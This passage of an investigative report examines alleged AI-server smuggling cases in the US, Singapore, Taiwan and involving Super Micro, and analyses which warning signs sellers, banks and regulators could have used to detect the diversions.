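Sellers have no public list of refused orders to check. If English had taken his April request to a competitor, the competitor would have received a signed certificate and the name of a Thai company with no history of failed checks. It is not publicly known whether English, Kelly or Zheng approached other server makers.

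Nvidia supplies GPUs to all the server makers, so it was better placed than any one of them to recognise a second attempt through another brand. It could have done so if it had recorded English's name along with the Thai company's and had received the new order for review. It could not have done so if the men had bought from a reseller's existing stock. Nvidia told CRN that the would-be smugglers "did not receive GPUs from us", which does not rule out a purchase from a reseller.

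A refusal is useful to the next seller only if that seller knows the reason, because honest buyers also lose orders over poor credit, incomplete papers or a delayed data centre. A failed attempt to verify the end user is a more specific warning sign of smuggling, and a buyer's quick return with a different end user is more specific still.

Some invented numbers illustrate how useful this warning sign might be. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 large orders are meant for diversion, and that 3 of those 10 come from buyers who recently failed an end-user check and returned with a new user. Suppose that 10 of the 990 honest orders have the same history. An order with that history would then have a 3 in 13 (23%) chance of being meant for diversion, compared with 1% for large orders overall. Most of the flagged buyers would still be honest, so the right response would be to check the new user thoroughly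 rather than refuse the order automatically.

Competitors have legal reasons not to exchange such information directly. A seller that wrongly labels a customer a smuggler could be sued, and companies that agree on whom to refuse could face antitrust claims. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could instead collect reports of refused orders and warn other sellers, but companies would need to file those reports and BIS would have to act within weeks. In the Houston case, Hao Global allegedly arranged its next pickup 18 days after agents stopped its GPUs in Atlanta.

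The November 2026 licence requirement, which covers Thailand, may help. Every seller to a Thai buyer would now have to apply to BIS, so the agency could notice if the same broker appeared in a second application with a different end user.

### The defendants' replies and the state of the case

Agents arrested Zheng on 22 March 2026, and Kelly and English surrendered three days later. In *Chinese national and two U.S. citizens charged with conspiring to smuggle*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of Georgia quotes an FBI official as saying that the men "attempted to bypass U.S. export laws", but notes that the charges are only accusations.

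A court in Atlanta issued criminal complaints on 20 March, which CRN incorrectly called an indictment. In May, Gerut reported that Zheng was in custody without bail and that the government had until June to decide on formal charges. English's lawyer declined to comment, Kelly did not respond, and Gerut could not reach Zheng. No later indictment, plea or dismissal is publicly known.

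## The server fraud prosecutions in Singapore and a parallel case in Taiwan

In early 2024, a server maker turned Tommy English away because nobody could verify his Thai customer. Around the same time, buyers in Singapore allegedly obtained servers from Dell, Super Micro and Asus by naming their own companies as the users. Singapore has since charged five people and six companies. No guilty plea or verdict is publicly known, so the account of their conduct below is based on allegations.

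On 26 February 2025, police and customs officers raided 22 locations and arrested nine people, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Three Men To Be Charged For Fraud By False Representation* (2025). The next day prosecutors charged Alan Wei and Aaron Woon, executives of the Aperia group of companies, and Li Ming, a Chinese national who allegedly controlled the company Luxuriate Your Life. At a hearing that March, prosecutors put the sums involved at about $250 million for Wei and Woon and $140 million for Li, as Devaraj reported in *Up to $1 million bail offered to 3 men charged with fraud* (2025). These add up to the widely quoted total of $390 million.

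### Why the charge is fraud on the suppliers

Singapore enforces export controls that many countries have agreed on, but not those that one country imposes alone. The American chip rules are unilateral, so breaking them is not in itself a crime in Singapore. The home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, told parliament that Singapore "will only investigate and enforce breaches of our own laws" (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Investigating breaches of other countries’ export controls*, 2026).

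Prosecutors therefore used section 424B of Singapore's Penal Code, which covers fraud by false representation and carries up to 20 years in prison. In the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam, Minister for Home Affairs* (2025), Shanmugam defined fraud as making false statements to induce people to do something they would not otherwise have done. In these cases, suppliers were allegedly misled into selling servers because they believed that a particular company would use them.

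On that definition, prosecutors have to prove what each defendant told a supplier, that it was false and that the defendant was dishonest. They must also prove that the Aperia executives agreed to deceive. They do not need to prove that the chips required an American licence or that any server reached China. Evidence that someone else ended up with the servers would help, but a company can honestly buy servers for itself and later sell them. A resale contract signed before the order would be much stronger evidence.

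The alleged harm is that the suppliers sold to buyers they would otherwise have refused. Nobody has alleged that they went unpaid. This could help the defence if a supplier's own staff knew or did not care who would receive the servers, although nobody has publicly alleged this in Singapore.

Shanmugam also suggested that buyers might have deceived Singapore's own agencies by misstating the servers' final destination in customs papers. Customs opened an inquiry under two trade laws, but none of the published charges is under either law.

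Suppliers hold much of the evidence in a case like this, including the emails and end-user statements. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), which concerns a related inquiry into another Singapore company, complained that Super Micro had given police only limited cooperation. Singapore first asked the American authorities for help with this in July 2025. It is unclear whether the limited cooperation has weakened the cases already charged, but the fraud case against Li consists entirely of two of the alleged frauds on Super Micro.

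### Aperia and the 917 servers

Wei was the chief executive of Aperia International and Woon its head of sales. The first charges concerned statements made to Dell and Super Micro in 2024. According to Chua's *New charges for 3 men allegedly linked to servers* (2025), the statement to Super Micro was a promise that the servers would go only to the authorised consignee or end users. In April 2026, prosecutors also charged Jenny Lim, the chief financial officer, with conspiring to tell Dell's Singapore branch that Aperia International would be the end user (Singapore Police Force, *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud*, 2026).

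In July 2026, the Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges For Offences* (2026) added Asus to the case as a third supplier and extended the period covered to November 2023 through February 2025. Wei, Woon and Lim now face eight fraud charges each. Prosecutors also charged three companies in the group: Aperia International with five counts, Aperia Cloud Services (II) with two and A-Speed Infotech with one.

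The charges against a fifth defendant, Shi Bingzhe, in November 2026 were the first public indication of who received the servers in bulk. Shi was a director of Superphi and chief operating officer of NJ Global Financial. Police allege that the two companies acquired 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). EconoTimes' *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case* (2026) places the transactions between May 2024 and February 2025.

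Shi faces 41 charges, one for each transaction. CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy* (2026) describes them as charges of consenting to money laundering by the two companies. The alleged proceeds of crime are the servers, which police say Aperia International obtained by fraud. Police also say Shi had reasonable grounds to believe this. Prosecutors will presumably have to prove Aperia's fraud as well to convict him.

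If the allegation is right, Aperia International was supplying servers to other companies about once a week while its executives told manufacturers that an Aperia company would use them. The 917 servers may account for nearly all of the $250 million. That would be about $273,000 per server, which is between the average prices in the Atlanta and Earthmade orders, $266,000 and $281,000. The similarity in price could be a coincidence. Police have not published the models or prices, and prosecutors gave the $250 million figure before they extended the charges.

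### Li Ming and Luxuriate Your Life

Prosecutors say Li made false statements to Super Micro twice in November 2023. They first accused him of claiming that Luxuriate Your Life would be the end user. In more specific charges in July 2026, they allege he said that the company would hold the servers and lease them to others, and that he was one of its employees. Police say he actually controlled it.

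A leasing company is a plausible buyer of AI servers, but its stated plan to lease them out should have led to more questions, because it meant somebody else would run them. Super Micro could have asked for the lessees' names, a contract with a data centre and the source of about $140 million, which would buy around 500 servers at the prices in the other cases. It is not publicly known whether Super Micro asked. Two months later it did question English's Thai order, if CRN correctly identified the server maker in that case.

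The company's age would not have raised suspicion, since a reporter at Shanmugam's press conference said that Luxuriate Your Life was registered in 2021, before the first chip controls. Its name suggests consumer goods more than data centres, but names are weak evidence, as the Janford case showed. Singapore's company register is more useful than Florida's for checking a company's line of business because it records main activities, and anyone can buy a company's profile for a few dollars. Published accounts of the case do not include the activities recorded for Luxuriate Your Life.

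The register might not have shown Li's role. Chua reports that investigators found a close association between Li, his wife and a nominee shareholder in one of the companies involved. Nominees, who hold shares for someone else, are legal and common in Singapore. An entry without Li's name would have been consistent with his alleged claim to be an employee, so checking the register might have reassured Super Micro instead of alerting it.

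Li also faces a charge under the Computer Misuse Act. Prosecutors originally accused him of gaining unauthorised access to a corporate account at OCBC, a Singapore bank, on 19 June 2024 and using it to make and receive transfers for Luxuriate Your Life. In July 2026 police described the charge as helping another person gain access to an account that belonged to a different company.

This may be a case of signal 7, money from a company that is neither the buyer nor the consignee. OCBC could have seen transfers that did not fit the account holder's business. But the date is seven months after the alleged statements to Super Micro, so this record could not have helped with the original decision to sell, though it could have helped stop any later deliveries. Nobody has said publicly whether money from the account went to Super Micro.

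Li faces two further charges, for running Luxuriate Your Life for a fraudulent purpose and for helping a director of another company neglect his duties. The second charge suggests that this director exercised little control over his company, which would have made it easier for others to use its name or bank account.

### The second leg to Malaysia

Shanmugam said that Dell and Super Micro supplied the servers to companies in Singapore, which then sent them to Malaysia. The ministry said in its statement on the wider investigation that the servers passed through Singapore without entering the local market. Singapore Customs and the freight forwarders would have had records of this journey before the servers left. The suppliers might also have known that the servers were in transit, if the delivery address was a warehouse at a port or airport. No dates or addresses are public for individual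 shipments, so we can't tell how long the servers stayed in Singapore.

Sending servers quickly from Singapore to Malaysia was normal on its own, but it looks suspicious alongside a statement that a Singapore company would use them. Companies routinely used their Singapore offices to buy hardware for other places. Free Malaysia Today's *Singapore charges one more individual with AI chip fraud* (2026) reports that Singapore accounted for 18% of Nvidia's revenue in the financial year covered by the company's February 2025 filing, but only about 1% of Nvidia's chips physically came to the country. Stopping every server bought in Singapore and sent abroad would have blocked a lot of legitimate trade.

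A Singapore cloud company could also have good reason to keep its servers in Malaysia, where land and power are cheaper. The company would still be the end user, and its statement to the supplier could be true. A supplier could usefully have asked which Malaysian data centre would receive the servers, and whether that data centre had a contract with the buyer. As in the ALX case, customs would not normally have had the buyer's promise to the supplier.

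The suppliers had a reason to check again before the transactions ended. *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (Gao and Hawkins, 2025) cites a December 2024 report in The Information that Nvidia had asked Dell and Super Micro to audit customers in Southeast Asia and confirm that they still had their servers. Aperia International was allegedly still passing servers to Shi's companies in February 2025. An inspector who had visited Aperia in December and asked to see machines by serial number would probably have found many missing. It is not publicly known whether either supplier inspected Aperia.

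### Why a cloud company is harder to flag than a shell

A seller could have questioned Hao Global's or Janford's first order with almost no research, but Aperia looked much more like a normal customer. Its parent, Aperia Cloud Services, was a Singapore technology company, and renting out computing power takes many servers, so repeated orders would have looked like growth.

Most of the customer signals are therefore of little use for such a buyer. Signal 2, a business that does not fit the order, is absent. Large payments are also easier to explain, since a cloud company may have investors or loans. Even money from China would have been ambiguous, because the rules then allowed Chinese companies to rent computing time abroad.

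A cloud company cannot easily explain buying more servers than it can run. At roughly 10 kilowatts for each eight-GPU server, 917 servers would need about 9 megawatts, before cooling. That is a lot of power in Singapore, which paused the construction of new data centres between 2019 and 2022. A supplier could have asked for the data centre contract and checked whether it covered enough power for the order.

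Comparing orders with data-centre capacity works only if somebody adds up the orders. The average transaction with Shi's companies involved 22 servers, which need about 220 kilowatts, and a modest cloud company might well have that much power. If Aperia's purchases were of similar size, and the group divided them among Dell, Super Micro and Asus, each supplier might have seen orders that fitted Aperia's capacity. Nvidia could more easily have seen the total, assuming that the servers contained its chips and that the manufacturers told it who the customers were. Aperia's data-centre capacity is not public, so nobody outside the case can tell how large the mismatch was.

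Aperia's bank could have looked at the pattern of Aperia's income instead. A cloud company normally receives regular fees from many customers and recovers the cost of a server over several years, while a wholesaler receives large sums from a few buyers and quickly pays similar sums to manufacturers. If Shi's two companies paid about what the servers cost, each transaction would have brought in about $6 million. A few months of such payments should have led the bank to ask what the companies were buying. But the published charges do not show how the companies paid or whether the money passed through Singapore.

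### The house and the other payments

Wei also faces three money laundering charges. Alkhatib (2026) reports in *Nvidia chips case* that one concerns a house on Chee Hoon Avenue, which Wei allegedly bought between July and October 2024. Police value it at about S$55 million, or $41 million at the exchange rate of March 2025. They allege that about S$38 million ($28 million) of the purchase money came from crime. The other two concern about S$5.8 million that Wei received in personal bank accounts. Police say S$3.2 million of this was criminal proceeds. Woon and Lim each face one charge over about S$1.2 million, most of it allegedly criminal proceeds.

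Police have barred anyone from selling the house and have seized about S$1 million from bank accounts.

The bank and lawyers for the house purchase handled a very large sum while Aperia's alleged resales were still going on. They may have received a convincing explanation. Prosecutors said in 2025 that one of the companies had apparently paid Wei an eight-figure dividend and Woon a seven-figure bonus, and a successful technology executive may well buy an expensive house. They could also have asked how a young cloud business could pay out so much when it should have been spending heavily on servers and data centres. The S$38 million is about 11% of the $250 million in alleged purchases, which is easier to imagine as profit from quick resales than from a few months of renting out computers, though Aperia may have had other income.

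After the raids, investigators asked banks for statements to trace the money linked to Wei and Woon. No mainland Chinese or Hong Kong payer appears in the published charges.

| Signal | Aperia companies | Luxuriate Your Life |
|---|---|---|
| 1. New since October 2022 | Not known | Registered in 2021, according to a reporter; first known order in November 2023, Super Micro |
| 2. Business does not fit the order | No: a cloud group needs servers | Possible: November 2023, Super Micro and the company register |
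| 3. End user cannot be verified | Yes, if the charges are right: from November 2023, the three suppliers, if they checked the data centre | Yes, if the charges are right: November 2023, Super Micro, if it contacted the lessees |
| 4. Delivery to a forwarder or trader | Not known: the Malaysian consignees are not public | Not known |
| 5. Misleading description | Not known: Customs was examining the declarations | Not known |
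| 6. Surge or rush | Possible: 2024, suppliers, but earlier orders are not public | Possible: November 2023, Super Micro |
| 7. Payer is neither buyer nor consignee | Not known | Possible: June 2024, OCBC |
| 8. Money from Hong Kong or mainland China | Not known | Not known |
| 9. Sums beyond known means | Not known: no public accounts of its revenue in the case | Possible: November 2023, Super Micro and the company's bank |
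| 10. Goods missing or closed to inspection | Possible: by December 2024, suppliers, if they carried out audits | Not known |

### DeepSeek, the missing destination and the court dates

The Taipei Times (2025) reported that local media had linked the three men to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company whose low-cost model had alarmed investors a month before the arrests. American officials were investigating whether DeepSeek had obtained Nvidia chips through Singapore. No public evidence shows that DeepSeek received any of these servers. Shanmugam said Singapore had acted on an anonymous tip that did not come from any government, and Nvidia said it had no reason to believe that DeepSeek had obtained controlled products from Singapore.

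Press accounts still differ on how the case began. Tan (2026), in *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case*, writes that it came to light after the American investigation of DeepSeek. This fits Shanmugam's account if publicity about that investigation prompted the tip, but it does not show that DeepSeek was the customer.

Whether the servers went to China is also unproven. Hess (2026), in *Exec pleads no guilty in Singapore over alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips*, describes them as rerouted there, but the police statements do not mention China as a destination. In March 2025, Shanmugam said there was some basis for assuming that the servers had left Malaysia, and that he did not want to speculate. Malaysia's trade ministry told reporters the same day that it was investigating, according to The Star's *Miti investigating allegation Nvidia's AI chips moved to Malaysia from Singapore*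 (2025), but no result is publicly known. Singapore has not confirmed which chips the servers contained either, and Shanmugam said only that they might be Nvidia's.

Hess reports that Wei has pleaded not guilty. His lawyers told Alkhatib that he and the three Aperia companies would contest every charge. They asked the authorities to take "regulatory flux" into account and said the sales had to comply with rules in several countries. Changing rules might explain why an executive misunderstood whether a licence was needed, but they are a weaker defence against the charge that he lied about who would use the servers.

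The most recent known court date for Wei and the three companies was a pre-trial conference on 14 August 2026, whose outcome is not public. Prosecutors charged Shi and his two companies on 13 November. No trial date is publicly known for any defendant.

### The 130 servers in Keelung

Prosecutors in Keelung, a port city in northern Taiwan, have brought a case that begins with a similar statement to a supplier, but they accuse the defendants of illegal export. On 24 August 2026 they charged nine people in connection with 130 servers containing Nvidia B300 chips, according to the Associated Press report *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (ABC News, 2026). The defendants include one person from Nvidia and two former Super Micro employees. *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (Focus Taiwan, 2026) counts eight defendants, and the published reports do not explain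 the difference.

Prosecutors say that 74 servers reached China by three routes.

| Alleged route from Taiwan | Servers |
|---|---|
| Through Indonesia to China | 50 |
| Directly to China | 16 |
| Through Japan and Hong Kong to mainland China | 8 |
| Stopped, still in Taiwan | 56 |

The buyer was Flying Tiger Tech, a Taiwanese company that trades in servers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs*, which draws on a Digitimes account of the indictment, Super Micro's Taiwanese subsidiary sold B300 systems only to approved buyers, who had to sign a promise not to resell them to customers in places such as China. Flying Tiger obtained approval and declared that it would use all 130 servers itself in Taiwan. Albatron Technology, a Super Micro distributor, placed the order for Flying Tiger, which limited what Super Micro could learn directly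 about the buyer.

A trading company that claims to be the end user of 130 AI servers clearly fits signal 2. The servers would draw nearly 2 megawatts, so Flying Tiger should have been able to name a data centre with that much power. Super Micro and Albatron both had reason to ask before delivery. A reviewer could also have looked up Flying Tiger's paid-in capital in Taiwan's free online company register and compared it with an order worth tens of millions of dollars. The published accounts do not include that figure.

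The order was also large enough to require a site visit, because the sellers' rules required staff to inspect the customer's site for orders of more than about eight servers. The published accounts do not describe what anyone saw at Flying Tiger's site. Prosecutors allege that an Nvidia manager named Chang was the "key figure" who authorised the release of the chips. Even if the people who approved the customer were part of the scheme, honest colleagues could have asked for photographs, serial numbers and the data centre's contract.

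Some of the defendants allegedly created fake websites and falsified information, and some set up a company in Japan that helped move eight of the servers. The registration dates of the websites and the Japanese company would have been harder to falsify, but none are public.

Flying Tiger had stated that it would install the servers in Taiwan, so exporting any of them contradicted that statement. Super Micro had the statement, and Taiwanese customs should have had a record of the export. If the export papers described the goods accurately, comparing serial numbers could have revealed the problem after the first shipment, whatever the destination. It is not publicly known how the exporters described the servers, when each group of servers left or whether customs had access to the end-user statements.

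The payment trail is also mostly unknown. EconoTimes' *Taiwan Prosecutors Charge Eight Over Alleged Diversion of 130 Servers* (2026) reports that prosecutors estimate the profit on the 74 servers at more than $21.2 million. That is about $286,000 per server, slightly more than the price of one of Earthmade's older machines. Payments with such a large margin should have stood out to the seller's bank, but the reports do not identify the payers or the banks.

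Super Micro said the arrests of its two former employees resulted from its cooperation with the Taiwanese authorities. It is unclear whether that cooperation also helped the authorities stop the last 56 servers. Nvidia said it would work with the authorities to resolve the allegations. Prosecutors want the maximum sentence of five years for four of the defendants, including Chang. No verdict is publicly known.

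## Super Micro servers and the dummy machines shown to inspectors

Prosecutors in Keelung have charged two former Super Micro employees, and federal prosecutors in New York have charged one of the company's founders. The New York prosecutors accuse the founder, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, then a senior vice president and board member, of conspiring to divert AI servers to China through a customer in Southeast Asia. His alleged partners were Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, from the company's Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026, but Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang has not appeared in court, so most of the details below remain allegations.

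Prosecutors say the customer, which they call Company-1, bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, more than eight times the total in the Earthmade case. About 5% of what Super Micro earned in those years came from this customer, according to The Wire China (2026).

Company-1 also went through more checks than any buyer in the earlier cases. Super Micro audited it twice, and an officer from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) inspected it once. Prosecutors say the machines on display at the second audit and the BIS inspection were "dummy" servers, physical replicas that did not work.

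### From the purchase order to the unmarked boxes

Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York. They allegedly told Company-1's executives to order servers from Super Micro as if the servers were for Company-1's own use. The indictment names the H100, H200 and B200 chips, according to Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*.

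Super Micro then had to approve the allocation of servers to Company-1. To get that approval, the defendants and Company-1's executives allegedly prepared false records that showed Company-1 as the end user.

Liaw's messages about one order in January 2025 suggest that he followed these sales closely. The Biden administration had just issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which Liaw expected to apply from 13 May. According to Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers*, he texted a Company-1 executive, "We need to speed these up before May 13!" A few days later he wrote that he could ship "all your 512 x B200 by Feb". Gerut takes this to mean 512 GPUs, which would fill 64 eight-GPU servers. It could also mean 512 servers, which would hold 4,096 GPUs, because server makers also refer to whole machines by their GPU model.

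The servers often went from the United States through Super Micro's facilities in Taiwan to Company-1, which allegedly had a logistics company repack them in unmarked boxes for China. The shipments to China needed a licence because American rules also cover goods re-exported from other countries, but neither the defendants nor Super Micro had one.

The logistics company was the outsider best placed to notice the diversion, because its staff handled Super Micro's servers, put them in unmarked boxes and presumably had the delivery addresses in China. In the Houston case, a representative of a similar company told agents what was in its warehouse. No such report is publicly known in the Super Micro case.

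The banks probably saw fewer warning signs. Nonpro Archive reports that Company-1's payments passed through financial institutions in New York, as dollar payments between foreign companies often do. Company-1 would have looked to them like a customer paying its supplier. Company-1's own bank could have seen whether the money came from China, but the money's source is not public.

### The compliance team's holds

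According to Nonpro Archive, Super Micro's compliance team put holds on shipments and began audits as Company-1's purchases grew, but Liaw and Chang allegedly took steps to have the holds lifted. It is unclear from the published accounts what reasons they gave or who released the goods.

David Rybicki, the K&L Gates lawyer, told Fortune (2026) that there had obviously been "serious compliance failures" and that the compliance function had apparently not detected the scheme. The holds suggest, though, that the team noticed something about Company-1 needed explaining, but either accepted a false explanation or lacked the power to keep the goods in place. A longer list of red flags would not fix the second problem. Super Micro would have needed a rule barring anyone in sales from helping to release a held order.

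A rule like this is hard to enforce against a founder. Liaw helped start the company in 1993, left after an accounting scandal in 2018, returned as an adviser in 2021, became a full-time executive again in 2022 and rejoined the board in December 2023. A compliance officer who doubted Company-1 therefore had to challenge a director who supported the sale.

Prosecutors describe Chang as a general manager, while Super Micro calls him a sales manager. Either way, he worked in the country that many of the servers passed through.

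Super Micro had already pleaded guilty in 2006 to illegally exporting computer equipment to Iran. Gerut reports that it made six exports between 2001 and 2003 through a distributor in Dubai. The company paid about $455,000 in a fine and two civil settlements. Prosecutors did not charge Liaw or the other founders in that case, but it means the company had known for almost twenty years that a buyer in a permitted country could be a cover for one in a forbidden country.

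### Two audits and a government inspection

Super Micro's compliance team began its first audit of Company-1 in late 2024, possibly as part of its response to Nvidia's reported request to check on customers in Southeast Asia. Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor, a Super Micro employee, to carry it out.

Chang also allegedly worked with Company-1's executives to manage the auditors' access and helped produce false lease agreements meant to show that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for the servers it was buying. It is not publicly known what the auditor saw or whether any dummy servers existed at that point.

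The second audit, in August 2025, was meant to be more rigorous. Beforehand, Sun and Chang allegedly filled Company-1's warehouses with dummy servers in Super Micro boxes. Sun estimated the work would need about 100 people, with forklift operators, meals and a shuttle bus to their hotel. Gerut mentions hundreds of dummies, while the U.S. Attorney's Office refers to thousands.

Afterwards Sun texted Liaw that the audit had gone smoothly and covered 2,107 units in three warehouses. Liaw replied, "That's spectacular!" New orders followed within days.

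Prosecutors allege that Super Micro's compliance worker was off site during the audit, enjoying entertainment that Company-1 paid for. It is unclear from the published accounts who counted the boxes. If Company-1's own people or someone who worked for Chang counted them, the audit report gave Super Micro little more than the customer's word.

In December 2025, a BIS officer came to check that the servers were at the location listed in the paperwork. Sun and another broker allegedly prepared some of the same dummies for the visit. Surveillance cameras recorded them using a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers. Sun allegedly told the officer that his name was "Michael" and that he worked for Company-1's law firm.

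It is unclear whether the officer believed him. Super Micro's chief executive, Charles Liang, wrote in a letter (Supermicro, 2026) that the scheme had deceived both federal authorities and the company's compliance team, but prosecutors describe the display only as an attempt to pass the inspection. The government may already have been suspicious, because the Attorney General said the investigation had lasted "over a year" when the Justice Department announced new charges on 8 December 2026 in *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment*.

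### Why boxes and serial numbers were poor evidence

A serial number sticker identifies a server only if it is still on the machine Super Micro printed it for. Once somebody had moved the stickers or made new ones, an auditor could count the boxes and match every serial number to the sales records without learning whether these were the servers Super Micro had sold.

Super Micro could have learned far more by switching on a few of the servers, because a non-working replica would have failed immediately. On a working server, it could have read the serial numbers stored in the electronics and each GPU's identifier, then compared them with its production records.

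The auditors would not have needed to test all 2,107 machines. If every machine was a dummy, testing one would have been enough. If only a tenth were dummies, a random sample of 29 would have had about a 95% chance of including at least one, since the chance of missing them all is 0.9^29, or about 5%. For the sample to be random, the auditors would have had to choose the machines themselves.

This test may be difficult to run in an ordinary warehouse, which may not have a suitable power supply for an AI server. The auditors could have brought equipment for a short test or taken the sample to a data centre. Neither seems too expensive for machines worth several hundred thousand dollars each.

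Electricity and network records can show that a customer is running a large number of servers, but not whether a boxed server is real, because even a real server uses no electricity in its box. The records would have been most useful for checking Company-1's earlier purchases, which it should have installed by August 2025 if it was the real end user.

| Check | Dummy in a box | Real server in a box | Real server in use |
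|---|---|---|---|
| Count the machines | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Read the serial number on the label | Passes, if the label matches | Passes | Passes |
| Switch it on and read its internal serial numbers | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Ask for electricity and network records | No activity | No activity | Activity that fits the number of servers |

Auditors should get these records from the data centre or the electricity company, not from the customer. Company-1 allegedly had false leases, so it might also have been willing to supply false electricity bills. Calling the landlord named in the leases, using contact details found independently, might have exposed the false leases in late 2024, when most of the $2.5 billion worth of servers had probably not yet shipped.

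None of these checks would have worked if the only honest person on the audit team was not at the warehouse. Super Micro could have reduced that risk by having the servers send their test results directly to its head office and having a second team choose the sample. A location check run by the chips would have depended even less on the people at the warehouse.

### The signs before the spring 2025 surge

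In about three weeks between late April and mid-May 2025, at least $510 million worth of US-assembled servers allegedly went to China through Company-1, a fifth of what Company-1 bought over the two years. Most of the warning signs that could have been used to stop this surge were in Super Micro's own files.

The growth in Company-1's purchases was the clearest warning sign. In the fiscal year that ended in June 2024, Company-1 was Super Micro's eleventh-largest customer, accounting for $99.7 million in revenue, or about $8 million a month. If the total of $2.5 billion is right, it bought at least $2.4 billion worth of servers over the following 18 months, an average of $133 million a month. The amount bought before April 2025 is not public, but purchases had grown enough by late 2024 for the compliance team to begin an audit.

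Fast growth was common among buyers of AI servers in 2024, but it should have mattered more in Company-1's case because the customer needed somewhere to run the machines. At prices from $281,000 (Earthmade's order) to perhaps $500,000 (a newer B200 machine), $2.5 billion would buy 5,000 to 8,900 servers. At 10 kilowatts each, they would need roughly 50 to 90 megawatts, before cooling. Data centres of that size are hard to hide and slow to build, so Super Micro could have asked for each one's address and visited it.

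The rush before 13 May was weaker evidence, because an honest company in Southeast Asia also had good reason to buy before a licence requirement took effect, and Super Micro had good reason to encourage it. Liaw's texts were private, but Super Micro could see the orders and delivery dates. An honest company would still have needed space and power for the servers, and those in the surge alone would have required about 10 to 18 megawatts of additional capacity.

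There was also a public warning in March 2025, when Singapore's home affairs minister named Super Micro as one of the suppliers in the Aperia and Luxuriate Your Life cases. That same month, a Company-1 executive sent Liaw a news article about alleged chip smugglers and wrote, "I'm very concerned Wally." Super Micro's compliance staff could not have read that message, but the news gave them reason to recheck their largest customers in the region before the surge began.

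The rented warehouses are harder to date because the published evidence that Company-1 kept its supposed servers in them comes from August and December 2025, after the surge. An honest auditor who asked to see the servers in late 2024 might have found them in a warehouse, found none, or found some of them running. The false leases suggest Super Micro was already asking where the machines would go.

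By August, storing so many servers should have looked suspicious, even if every box had held a real one. At Earthmade's price, 2,107 servers would be worth about $590 million. AI hardware loses value quickly, and if its useful life is five years, that many servers would lose about $10 million in value each month they sat in boxes. An honest company may have to store new machines if construction or a power connection is late, but it would not normally order more within days, as Company-1 allegedly did. Super Micro could have refused further deliveries until a sample of the earlier servers was running.

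### When an insider vouches for the buyer

Company-1 must have looked like a good customer compared with Hao Global or Janford. It had been buying for at least a year, and nothing public suggests it failed to pay. It had end-user papers and data-centre leases, had passed an audit, and had the support of one of the seller's founders.

Most of these assurances allegedly came from the same few people. The defendants and Company-1's executives produced the end-user papers, and Chang helped with the leases and arranged the auditor. The documents agreed because these people were working together, so a reviewer who treated them as three independent confirmations would have been much too confident.

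Inside help can make paperwork less useful for spotting smugglers. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 95% of honest buyers can produce complete papers but only 50% of smugglers can. Complete papers then nearly double the odds that a buyer is honest. If an insider tells the smuggler exactly what the reviewers want, perhaps 95% of smugglers can produce complete papers too, and the papers no longer help reviewers distinguish them from honest buyers. An unannounced visit or a call to the landlord remains more useful, because the insider may not be able to prepare for it.

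A separate internal review in 2024 also found nothing. Board member Susie Giordano led it after Super Micro's outside auditor, EY, resigned. She examined 11 export transactions and found no evidence that anyone at the company had tried to evade export controls or knew of any diversion, according to Gerut (2026), *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*. The alleged scheme was already under way by then. It is not publicly known whether any of the 11 transactions involved Company-1. Even if some did, a review of the documents alone might have found them in order.

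The table gives the signals for Company-1, leaving out what only Liaw or Chang knew.

| Signal | Company-1 | Outsider with the record |
|---|---|---|
| 1. New since October 2022 | Not known | Super Micro, company register |
| 2. Business does not fit the order | Possible: late 2024, if its data-centre space was false | Super Micro, the landlords |
| 3. End user cannot be verified | Yes, as alleged: from 2024 | Super Micro, if it contacted the data centres |
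| 4. Delivery to a forwarder or trader | Not known: Company-1's business is not public | Super Micro, carriers |
| 5. Misleading description or packaging | Yes, as alleged: 2024–2025, unmarked boxes | The logistics company |
| 6. Surge or rush | Yes: by late 2024, and again in spring 2025 | Super Micro |
| 7. Payer is neither buyer nor consignee | Not reported | Super Micro, banks |
| 8. Money from Hong Kong or mainland China | Not known | Company-1's bank |
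| 9. Sums beyond known means | Possible: 2024–2025 | Company-1's bank, Super Micro's credit staff |
| 10. Goods not installed or closed to inspection | Yes: August 2025, possibly late 2024 | Super Micro, later BIS |

Before the surge, the growth in orders was the only warning sign that Super Micro's honest staff could clearly see. They could probably also have exposed the false end user, but only with a check that neither Liaw nor Chang controlled. Although this is the largest of the charged cases, it gave staff fewer clear signs than ALX, a far smaller buyer, which showed seven.

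Nvidia might have been a more independent reviewer. It tried and failed to verify an end user, which appears to have stopped the first Thai order in early 2024, but it is not publicly known whether it tried to verify Company-1. Support records could also be a warning sign. Thousands of servers in regular use should generate steady repair requests, so a customer that bought that many and rarely asked for help would warrant a call. The published accounts do not describe Company-1's support history.

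### Super Micro's position

Super Micro is not a defendant. On the day the court unsealed the indictment, the company published *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026), which identified the three men's positions. It put Liaw and Chang on leave and ended its relationship with Sun. Liaw resigned from the board the next day, and the company later cut its remaining ties with him and Chang. In his letter, Liang called Super Micro a victim of the scheme.

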